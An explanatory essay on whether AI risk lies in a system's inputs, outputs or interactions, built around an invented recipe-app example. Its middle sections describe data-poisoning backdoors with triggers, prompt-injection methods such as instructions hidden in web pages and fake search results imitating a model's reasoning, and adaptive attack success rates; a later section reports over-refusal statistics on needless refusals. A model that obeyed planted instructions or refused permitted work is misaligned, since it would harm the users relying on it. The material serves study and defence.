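# Where AI risk is located: in what a system receives, what it produces, or how it interacts with its surroundings

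## What does it mean to say where an AI risk is located?

AI risk assessment means finding out how an artificial intelligence system could do harm, how likely the harm is, and what would make it less likely. When a system does harm, investigators can look for the cause in its inputs, its outputs, or its interaction with the people, software and institutions around it. Inputs include training data, users' requests and web pages the system reads. Outputs are its answers and actions. Where investigators look affects how they test the system, and different tests can produce different verdicts on it.

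Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms, which an invented example helps to clarify. In this example, a user types what is in the fridge into a recipe app, and the app suggests a dish. Some of the app's users have food allergies.

The *model* is the trained network inside the recipe app, which takes in text and produces text. The *system* is the model together with everything the company has built around it, such as standing instructions, a filter for rude replies, a memory of earlier dinners, and a screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. Its example is a chatbot, which a company makes by adding content filters and a user interface to a model. The *deployment environment* is outside the system, and for the recipe app it includes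 the cooks, the supermarket whose stock the app can look up, and the permissions that determine whether the app may spend a user's money.

An *input* is anything the system receives, and an *output* is anything it produces, such as a recipe or an order to the supermarket. An input and the resulting output form an *exchange*. In an *interaction*, outputs change the user or the surroundings and those changes shape later inputs, so an interaction takes more than one exchange. For example, a cook who has had ten good dinners from the app may stop typing "no peanuts".

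*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act describes an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition mentions that a system may adapt after deployment, but not that the changed environment can affect the system's next input. The Act also distinguishes training data, which are used to fit the system's parameters, from input data, on which the finished system bases an output. Counting both as inputs is simpler, since mistakes can enter through either.

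### Hazard, harm and risk

Long before language models existed, safety engineers had separate terms for aspects of danger that people often confuse in everyday speech. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* is the damage itself. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adopts a sequence from ISO 12100, the international standard for safe machine design, in which a *hazardous situation* comes between the two. For example, a hot surface is a hazard even in an empty room. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the surface, and the harm is the burn.

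The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide to the risk standard for medical devices, points out that wrong information doesn't injure anyone directly but is a link in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard. On that reading, if a bad recipe exposes someone with a cashew allergy to cashews, the hazard is the cashew, and the recipe is a cause of the exposure. The same reasoning covers much of the harm a language model can do, because most of what it produces is information, and somebody usually has to believe it or act on it before anyone gets hurt. But a cruel message can hurt the person who reads it, and a system with the right permissions can act without anyone reading its output.

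Some definitions of harm are broader than others. The entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of engineering terms, covers physical injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, adds psychological, social and economic damage, and even the failure to deliver a benefit. If the company behind the recipe app had turned away everyone with an allergy, it would have done no harm by the dictionary's definition but might have done some by the regulator's.

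*Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, defines *risk* as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also define risk in terms of probability and severity, though NIST's definition allows for good consequences too.

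Anyone who has studied the model can describe a hazard, but to state the risk they also need to know something about the world. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a language model whose completions encode bias against some groups. She rates the severity of this hazard "critical" and its likelihood "occasional", which covers anything from one in a thousand to one in ten, and multiplies the two to get a risk index. Khlaaf explains that the likelihood range is so wide because working out such probabilities for AI systems is an open problem, since the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

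Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and she thinks assessing such a model for every conceivable task at once is intractable. Makers of automated vehicles similarly specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the same practice in older industries, where a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, always concerns a given application in a given operating environment.

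### Three meanings of "located"

Someone who asks where a risk is located may want to know where the cause enters, where a test can detect the problem, or where someone can best prevent the harm. People easily confuse these questions, and the answers can differ for the same harm.

Suppose a recipe website mistakenly tagged a cashew sauce as nut-free, and the page ended up in the training data for a cooking app's model. A user tells the app that she cannot eat nuts and asks for a pasta dish. The app suggests pasta with the sauce and orders the ingredients. She eats it and has an allergic reaction.

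The cause entered through the training data, but to find it there, a tester would have to spot one wrong tag in an enormous amount of text. Reading the recipe alone would not help much either, since cashew sauce is fine for most people. The mistake shows when someone reads the request and the recipe together, so it is best detected in the exchange. Prevention may be easiest at the checkout. The supermarket already has a record of which products contain nuts, and the app could compare the shopping basket with the user's allergies before it pays. That check would work even if nobody found the bad web page.

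So one engineer can call this a data problem and another can call it a product-design problem without disagreeing, because they are answering different questions.

Product-safety regulators routinely separate the questions. OPSS describes a causal analysis in which a *trigger event* starts the trouble, *controls* can stop the trigger from leading to the bad event, and *mitigating events* can prevent the consequences once the bad event has happened. In the app example, the wrong tag would be the trigger, and the basket check would be a control. An adrenaline pen in the user's handbag would be a mitigating event, because it would make the harm less severe without changing the app's inputs or outputs.

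Detecting problems also differs from preventing them in aviation. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Test flights without crashes are evidence of safety, but only one part of the argument for it. Feakins and colleagues use this comparison to criticise developers of advanced AI, who they say too often argue that a system is safe to release because testers looked for problems just before release and found none.

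The word *cause* is another source of confusion. Khlaaf separates security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Someone trained in security will look for causes among the inputs and expect to find an attacker there. That is sensible for some risks, but in the cashew case nobody attacked anything.

### Expected harm as a product

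A little arithmetic makes the relation between inputs, outputs and setting easier to see. Let *c* stand for the setting, meaning a particular product in a particular deployment environment. Let *x* be an input and *y* an output. Then:

Expected harm in *c* = Σₓ Σᵧ P(*x* | *c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × S(*x*, *y*, *c*)

P(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the system receives input *x* in that setting. P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that it answers with *y*. S(*x*, *y*, *c*) is the expected severity of what follows, given the input, the output and the setting. The two sums run over every possible input and output. Nobody could calculate this for a real system, because there are far too many inputs and outputs, and the severity depends on a chain of human behaviour. The expression is used here to keep track of which part of the risk each source is discussing.

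Looking for risk in the requests a system receives means examining P(*x* | *c*), and looking for it in the system's answers means examining P(*y* | *x*, *c*). Training data affect this second factor, since they shape how the model responds to every later request. Looking for risk in the surroundings means examining mainly S, but the setting *c* appears in all three factors. It affects who asks, how the system answers (through its instructions and filters, for instance), and what happens next.

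The numbers in this example are invented. The app receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 (1%) come from users with an allergy. Of the replies to those users, 200 (2%) are unsafe recipes. If the app only shows recipes on a screen, people read the ingredients and notice most of the mistakes, so they eat 10% of the unsafe dishes. If the app orders the finished meal automatically, they eat 90%. Each unsafe meal eaten counts as one harm.

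| Version of the app (all numbers invented) | Requests from allergic users | Unsafe share of replies to them | Share of unsafe dishes they eat | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the recipe | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 20 |
| Orders the meal automatically | 10,000 | 2% | 90% | 180 |
| Orders automatically, with a better model | 10,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 45 |
| Orders after the user confirms the ingredients | 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 40 |

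Harms rise ninefold from the first row to the second, although the model is the same. A *model-only test*, which sends fixed prompts to a model and scores the replies, would find the same 2% for both. The third row is a stronger case against judging products by their models. Its model gives unsafe answers a quarter as often as the other model, but the product still does more than twice as much harm as the more cautious product with the worse model.

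The risk of the automatic version is a product of several factors, so it has no single true location, in the ordering or anywhere else. All 180 harms would disappear if there were no allergic users, if there were no unsafe recipes, or if nobody ate the food. Crediting each of these factors with the harms that its removal would prevent gives a total of 540, three times as many as there were. Halving any one of the factors leaves 90 harms. More data cannot settle an argument about which factor is the real location of the risk.

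We can, by contrast, attribute a *change* in harm to a cause. Automatic ordering added 160 harms with this model. With the better model, it would have added 40, raising the total from 5 to 45. A feature and a model's mistakes therefore each affect how dangerous the other is. This does not show that safety is never a property of a model, which is a stronger claim that needs its own argument.

The factors do differ in what reducing them requires and whom it affects. Retraining the model is expensive, but every product that uses the model benefits. A confirmation screen adds a tap for each user and helps only this one app. Turning allergic users away costs the company almost nothing but denies the app to the people who may need it most. The company could also hire someone to check every order. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, warn that such review causes delay, which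 can matter in urgent decisions, and they report a concern from medicine that the human checker may be blamed for a failure that began in an opaque machine.

Different organisations can also see different factors. NIST observes that a developer often lacks information about how others will use its system, and that a company deploying it may overlook risks in its own particular use. The developer of the recipe model might know the 2% quite well and have no idea about the 90%. NIST adds that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. In this example, they could differ because the laboratory tests don't include an actual dinner.

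In repeated use, inputs depend on the system's earlier outputs, which the expression does not yet account for. The probability of the input at step *t* becomes P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁, *c*), so the factor meant to describe the user now also depends on what the system has produced. This can increase or reduce harm, as two examples show, again with invented numbers. If a month of good dinners makes people careless, and they eat 30% of the unsafe dishes the app shows them instead of 10%, the 20 harms become 60. If the app begins by asking about allergies, users then mention them, and the unsafe share falls from 2% to 0.5%, the 20 harms become 5. A test with fixed prompts would miss both effects, because the tester wrote each prompt before seeing the previous reply.

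### Taxonomies that sort risks by origin

Several published catalogues assign locations to AI risks. They answer different questions from among the three above, even where they all use causal language, so they conflict less than they appear to.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) aims to classify risks by cause, grouping them by where they originate. It has four categories: input, inference (the stage at which a trained model processes a request), output, and non-technical. IBM, which built the Atlas, uses the same four on its project page. The entry for hallucination, the production of false or unfounded content, shows a difficulty with this approach. The Atlas files hallucination under output, but explains that it matters because false outputs mislead users, who may carry them into further documents. The entry also lists "overreliance" as a related risk, taken from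 a list by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. That name describes what the user does with the output rather than what the system produces.

None of the Atlas's four categories is for interaction. The case of the cook who stops typing "no peanuts" after ten good dinners would have to go under input, because a word is missing from the request, or under output, because the recipe is unsafe, or perhaps under non-technical. Each choice leaves out the sequence of events that produced the danger. The Atlas is meant as a shared vocabulary from which a company picks the risks that apply to its own use, so it treats the setting as a way to select risks but not as a source of them.

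*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety filters also from IBM, uses a blunter scheme. It broadly attributes the risks of using language models to two main sources, inputs and outputs, then lists ten risks and marks where each may occur. Six of them, including violence, profanity and social bias, are marked under both prompt and response. If most risks have both sources, "source" means the place where a detector might catch something, and can hardly mean the place where the cause enters. This is a reasonable way to divide the work of a filter that reads prompts and responses, but it doesn't explain how harm comes about.

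Even as a list of detection points, it has a gap. Two of the risks on the response side are poor groundedness, where an answer makes claims its source documents do not support, and poor answer relevance, where the reply fails to address the question. Nobody can spot either by reading the response alone, because both are faults in the relation between an input and an output, as the cashew sauce was. The first round of training data for the filter also leaves out longer sequences. Padhi and colleagues took the opening message from each of a set of recorded conversations, discarded the later turns, and paired the opening with a fresh reply. Human annotators labelled 7,000 of these pairs, none of which could show a danger that builds up over a conversation.

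The oldest and most detailed of the three schemes comes from *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They noted that most earlier taxonomies had classified risks by output content, and instead divided the system into four modules: one that receives prompts; the language model with its training data; a toolchain of software, hardware and external tools; and one that passes the output on. They distributed 12 risks and 44 more specific topics across these modules.

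The paper's opening example is a leak of private information, which it traces to three modules at once. A hostile prompt may have drawn the information out, which calls for defences against such prompts; the model may reveal private details, which calls for training that protects privacy; or a tool may have a security hole, which needs repair. The scheme therefore works best as a list of places where an engineer can fix something, and the paper recommends it for that use. It also covers failures that a scheme based on prompts and responses leaves out. For example, ChatGPT once exposed users' chat histories because of a flaw in an open-source software library, which reading prompts would not have revealed.

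But all four modules lie inside the system. Cui and colleagues have no module for the user or the setting, so they put risks that belong there under other headings. Unhelpful uses of a model's text come under the output module, although it is people who use the text. Multi-step jailbreaks, in which an attacker leads a model towards forbidden content over a series of messages, come under the input module, although the attacker can base each new message on the model's last reply. The recipe app's automatic ordering might count as part of the toolchain, since ordering is a tool, but no module would cover the fact that people go on to eat 90% of the unsafe meals.

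Engineers have methods that start from the connections between parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one, systems-theoretic process analysis, as a way to look for accidents caused by interactions between system parts, human factors and environmental conditions, and not only by the failure of single components. Khlaaf lists it among the techniques that software safety needs, in addition to hazard analysis and rigorous development, to study behaviour that emerges when sub-systems interact. She thinks the component-by-component techniques that AI researchers have borrowed from hardware engineering are unsuitable for AI systems, because those techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates.

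The AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* use the term *systemic risk* for risks located in different places. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Report uses the term for risks that come from changes in human behaviour, organisations or society, rather than directly from capabilities, and it notes that the two definitions differ. If a million households stopped reading food labels because an app had always done it for them, the Report's definition would cover the danger, but the Act's would cover it only if it could be tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

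## When does the danger lie in what the system receives?

On the input account, an AI system is harmless until it receives something bad. The best argument for this account is a comparison in which the model, tools and user stay the same and only one piece of text changes. If the system behaves well without the text and badly with it, the danger seems to come from the text.

Bad text can reach a model during training, or it can reach the finished system later, in a web page or an email that the system reads for its user. In both cases the user has done nothing wrong. (A user who asks for help with a crime also supplies a bad input, but then the system has to judge the user's intent, which is a different problem.)

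### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant a *backdoor* by publishing documents that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Bigger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to write an unrealistic amount, and the size of the training set seemed to protect the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage is what matters. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

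They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As is usual, the larger models got more text, typically about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is easy to measure. They compared the perplexity of the model's text, a score for how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

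A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of those tokens, an attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

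The pattern also held for *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a helpful assistant. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

The result has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. Gibberish is also simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler behaviour would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the safety training a model gets before release. Earlier findings on this are inconclusive, and in one of the team's experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

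Even so, a backdoor would be hard to find. The poisoned documents are hard to spot among the rest of the training text, and a tester who sends the finished model ordinary prompts will get ordinary replies unless she happens to guess the trigger. Deleting the documents after training would not remove the backdoor, because by then it is in the model's parameters.

### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

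An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the training data. Suppose the recipe app reads a web page to find a dinner recipe, and someone has hidden an instruction in the page for any AI that reads it to add a set of kitchen knives to the basket. If the app adds the knives, it has followed a stranger's instruction as if the cook had given it.

A similar problem occurs with databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a careless website builds the command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. Websites can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

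This cure does not carry over to language models, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The company's instructions, the cook's request and the stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with special privileges that someone without them can trick into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is inherently confusable and that nobody may ever completely fix the vulnerability.

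Developers try to set a boundary with an *instruction hierarchy*. As *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes it, they label each piece of text by its source and train the model to put the company's instructions above the user's, and both above anything a tool returns. But the model learns this ranking from examples, so it is a strong tendency that the software does not enforce. It failed in one attack in the paper, when a fake search result imitated the style of the model's own reasoning and the model treated the planted text as something it had already thought.

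### Two scores

Measuring how often injections succeed takes experiments. *AgentDojo* (2024) became the standard design, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases for *agents*, systems in which a model uses tools over a series of steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the test works. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The tester also plants a hostile instruction where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. The instruction might tell the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent carried out the instruction, for example by sending the data or transferring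 money.

AgentDojo measures *attack success*, the share of hostile instructions that the agent carries out, and *task success*, the share of ordinary jobs that it completes. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both to test a guard, a second model placed between the agent and its tools. Both scores are needed because a guard that blocked every tool call would get a perfect score for security but make the agent useless.

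The second score also shows when an agent wrongly ignores all instructions in the content it reads. A cook who asks the app to follow a recipe on a web page, for example, wants it to take instructions from that page. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* also uses, therefore includes third-party instructions that help with the task.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's creators described its attacks as relatively simple. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that by mid-2025 fixed attacks of this sort no longer succeeded against newly released models. Anyone relying on scores from such attacks could have concluded that prompt injection was no longer a problem.

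That conclusion is flawed because an attacker changes P(*x* | *c*), the term in the expression for expected harm that gives the probability of the system receiving input *x*. This probability normally depends on what users happen to ask, but an attacker chooses *x* after seeing which inputs work, so it becomes concentrated on the inputs where the model is weakest. Testing on a fixed set of existing attacks measures their average success rate, but an attacker needs only one that works. Developers can also train on known attacks, which lowers the measured success rate without necessarily protecting against new ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that models trained on handwritten attacks may fail against unseen attacks even in the same scenario.

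*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that work through the prompt. One marks off trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. An automated attacker that searched for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for one small model on AgentDojo tasks. The highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with the built-in attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks did badly against adaptive ones.

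The DeepMind team went furthest, setting 16 AI agents to work on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes, saw how the target model responded, and had up to 320 tries between them. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attackers try to make the assistant also record a made-up blood pressure reading. Attacks succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, and in at least 90 against each of the others. Yet attacks reused from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

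The attacker's ability mattered as much as the number of tries. Within the first 150 tries, attacks on Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when Argon was also the attacker, and in none or almost none when weaker Gemini models were. A robustness score therefore depends on the attacker used in the test, and it can become outdated when a better attacker appears, even if the tested model hasn't changed.

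The 34 is not a good estimate of the rate of real harm, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around Gemini and deliberately chose harmless actions as the attackers' goals. A model that would refuse to send out someone's bank details might still log a blood pressure reading. The researchers reply that routine steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. In a smaller comparison with the outer defences on, their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using at most 25 tries in each.

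An adaptive test already tests an interaction, since the model's outputs shape the attacker's next input. In this case, testing the interaction makes the system look more dangerous, and it can overstate the danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the company's test results, notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every failed attempt.

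### Current success rates

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the public competition with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually also had to leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose in step with the number of attempts throughout the competition.

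Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking. This is fair with respect to what attackers can see, but the results also depend on the participants' skill, which was limited. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained specifically to write injections, on scenarios from the same competition, and it succeeded in far more of them than the human participants had.

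OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the paper calls its most robust model against prompt injection so far. But in Anthropic's tests with a later set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against the strongest version of GPT-5.6, 20.8% against its predecessor, and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so the comparison deserves some caution. Still, GPT-5.6's small gain over its predecessor is what we would expect if training against one attacker protects only partly against others.

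The system card also has results from tougher tests, with attacks by professional red-teamers in the browser and by a trained attacking program elsewhere. These are the figures for Opus 5 when it reasons before answering:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
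| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same share of successful attempts but very different shares of breached scenarios. If each coding attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰, or about 67%, and about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have been breached. Only 13 were, so the successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak. An attacker who can choose the scenario will care about those, and the 0.56% average is of little use to her.

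The zero in the last row prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is a large improvement on the previous Opus model, which was breached in 81 of the 129 scenarios without the added safeguards. But zero breaches in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the product will encounter. The row for the coding attacker may also be optimistic, because that attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

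### What the injected text can reach

The zero is also a result for the whole product, which adds safeguards to the model. The model alone gave way in 11 scenarios. The safeguards that stopped the remaining attacks include one that inspects incoming content and another that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. This supports the objection that the danger doesn't lie in the input alone. A hidden instruction can steal data only if the system holds private data, has permission to use it, and can send it outside. The line about kitchen knives has no effect on an app that cannot spend money. David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

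The setting also affects how often attacks work. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

The objection is right about theft, but it doesn't cover every injection. In one of David C's own examples, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him for interview. The trick works even if the system has no secrets, permissions or outside channel, although a recruiter still has to act on the score.

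Defenders of the input account reply that the input is the part the attacker controls. In the tests by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker may alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the tools themselves or the user's own settings. The system had the same permissions before the attack, when nothing went wrong, and only the text changed. This is a good reason to blame the attacker and to build tests that vary the text.

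Locating the danger in what the system receives is a weaker guide to prevention, because a company cannot control what strangers write but can decide what its system may do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences in more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on systems that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secret got past it in 15,000 attacks. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An app that followed the rule could still read a stranger's recipe, but it could not order a set of knives while doing so, because the stranger would not have permission to order them.

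## Can a system be judged by what it produces?

A hidden instruction, a mistake in the training data or a user's bad intentions can do damage only when the system answers or acts. On the view that risk lies in what a system produces, testers can therefore check its outputs without tracing where a danger came from. This seems like less work than checking inputs, because people can ask for the same dangerous information in countless ways, but the information itself changes little.

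### Violation rates and needless refusals

In an output-based evaluation, the developer writes a policy describing unacceptable outputs. Testers then collect prompts that ask for such outputs and send them to the model. A grader, now usually another language model but sometimes a person, compares each reply with the policy. The share of replies that break the policy is the *violation rate*.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests. Testers therefore also send acceptable prompts on sensitive subjects and report the *over-refusal rate*, the share of these that the model declines. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on a set of cybersecurity coding tests, but also refused more of the acceptable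 ones.

For example, Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 used prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran the prompts on the model alone and on the model with the standing instructions of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Neither setup included the live product's extra filters.

| What Anthropic tested | Harmful requests: replies that did not help with the harm | Acceptable requests: refusals |
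|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 with claude.ai's instructions | 98.54% | 0.47% |

With the instructions, the violation rate falls from 3.66% to 1.46%, and needless refusals rise about fivefold. (The comparison is not quite clean. The first row combines runs with and without a reasoning step, while the chatbot always reasons first.)

Whether this is a good trade depends on who is sending the requests and how serious the harm is. Suppose a hypothetical product receives 1,000,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 10,000 are harmful. At these rates, the instructions would prevent 220 harmful replies and cause 3,762 needless refusals, or about 17 for each harmful reply prevented. That seems worthwhile if the harmful replies concern weapons, but not if they concern something as minor as parking fines.

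Written out, the violation rate for *n* prompts is:

Violation rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ V(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

V is 1 if the reply *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*ᵢ breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. The tester's choice of prompts replaces the probability of each input in the expression for expected harm, and V replaces the severity, so a mild breach counts as much as a serious one.

The choice of prompts can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests built around real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, because its older tests had become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. It also advises against comparing scores across its own system cards, since the policies, graders and prompts change. Scores from different companies are even less comparable.

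Output grading now covers actions as well as text. OpenAI grades what the model does with connected software as well as its final message. This matters for a product like the recipe app, which could order cashew sauce for someone with an allergy and still reply "Done!"

Another difficulty is that a reply may comply with a policy and still harm the user. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests measured only whether the model had violated the policy, when he cared most about whether the reply helped or harmed the user. Anthropic's review of Opus 5 contains an example. When the model tried to convince people with disordered eating that they were eating too little, it calculated calorie totals and body mass index for them more often than earlier models did. The company's policy experts noticed the pattern by reading transcripts. Anthropic describes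 the behavior as well-intentioned, and anyone can find the same numbers online. Calorie totals in a recipe app are harmless to most readers, but specialists in eating disorders advise against drawing attention to such figures.

### From apparent intent to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to recognise requests they should refuse. The model judged from the prompt whether the user meant harm, then either complied in full or refused outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) described how this could go wrong and what OpenAI had done instead for GPT-5.

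They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it with specific figures. The other asked more bluntly how to do it, and o3 refused. At least one response was a mistake. If the details were too dangerous to give out, o3 should have withheld them both times, and if they were harmless, it had no reason to refuse.

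OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, points out that someone asking such a question might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. A request with both innocent and harmful uses is called *dual-use*. The prompt doesn't show which use the person has in mind, and anyone with bad intentions can learn to phrase it politely.

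The new method, *safe-completions*, trains the model to help as much as the policy allows. The model answers harmless requests in full. For dual-use requests, it gives general guidance but leaves out details that would make it easy to misuse. When it cannot safely meet any part of a request, it refuses, explains why and suggests an alternative. Given the engineering version of the fireworks prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

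OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. It used to consider whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime, and now considers whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, as long as it sticks to commonly known methods.

Most of the change is in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries out replies and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. Two grading models score each reply from 0 to 1. One scores its helpfulness, *h*, and the other its safety, *s*, where 1 means full compliance with the policy and 0 means a severe or definite violation. The reward is the product:

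*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can score well on *h* by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

To see what the formula rewards, suppose someone asks the recipe app how to hide the taste of peanuts in a curry. They may be cooking for a fussy child, or trying to feed peanuts to someone with an allergy. The scores here are invented.

| Possible reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
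|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with a few details missing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General advice on strong flavours, with a reminder to tell guests about the nuts | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal, with a nut-free recipe instead | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because training multiplies the two scores, the full instructions score zero, however useful they are. If training averaged the scores instead, the instructions would get 0.50, almost as much as the 0.55 for a flat refusal. Multiplying them also rewards the model for doing better than a flat refusal, which refusal training did not do.

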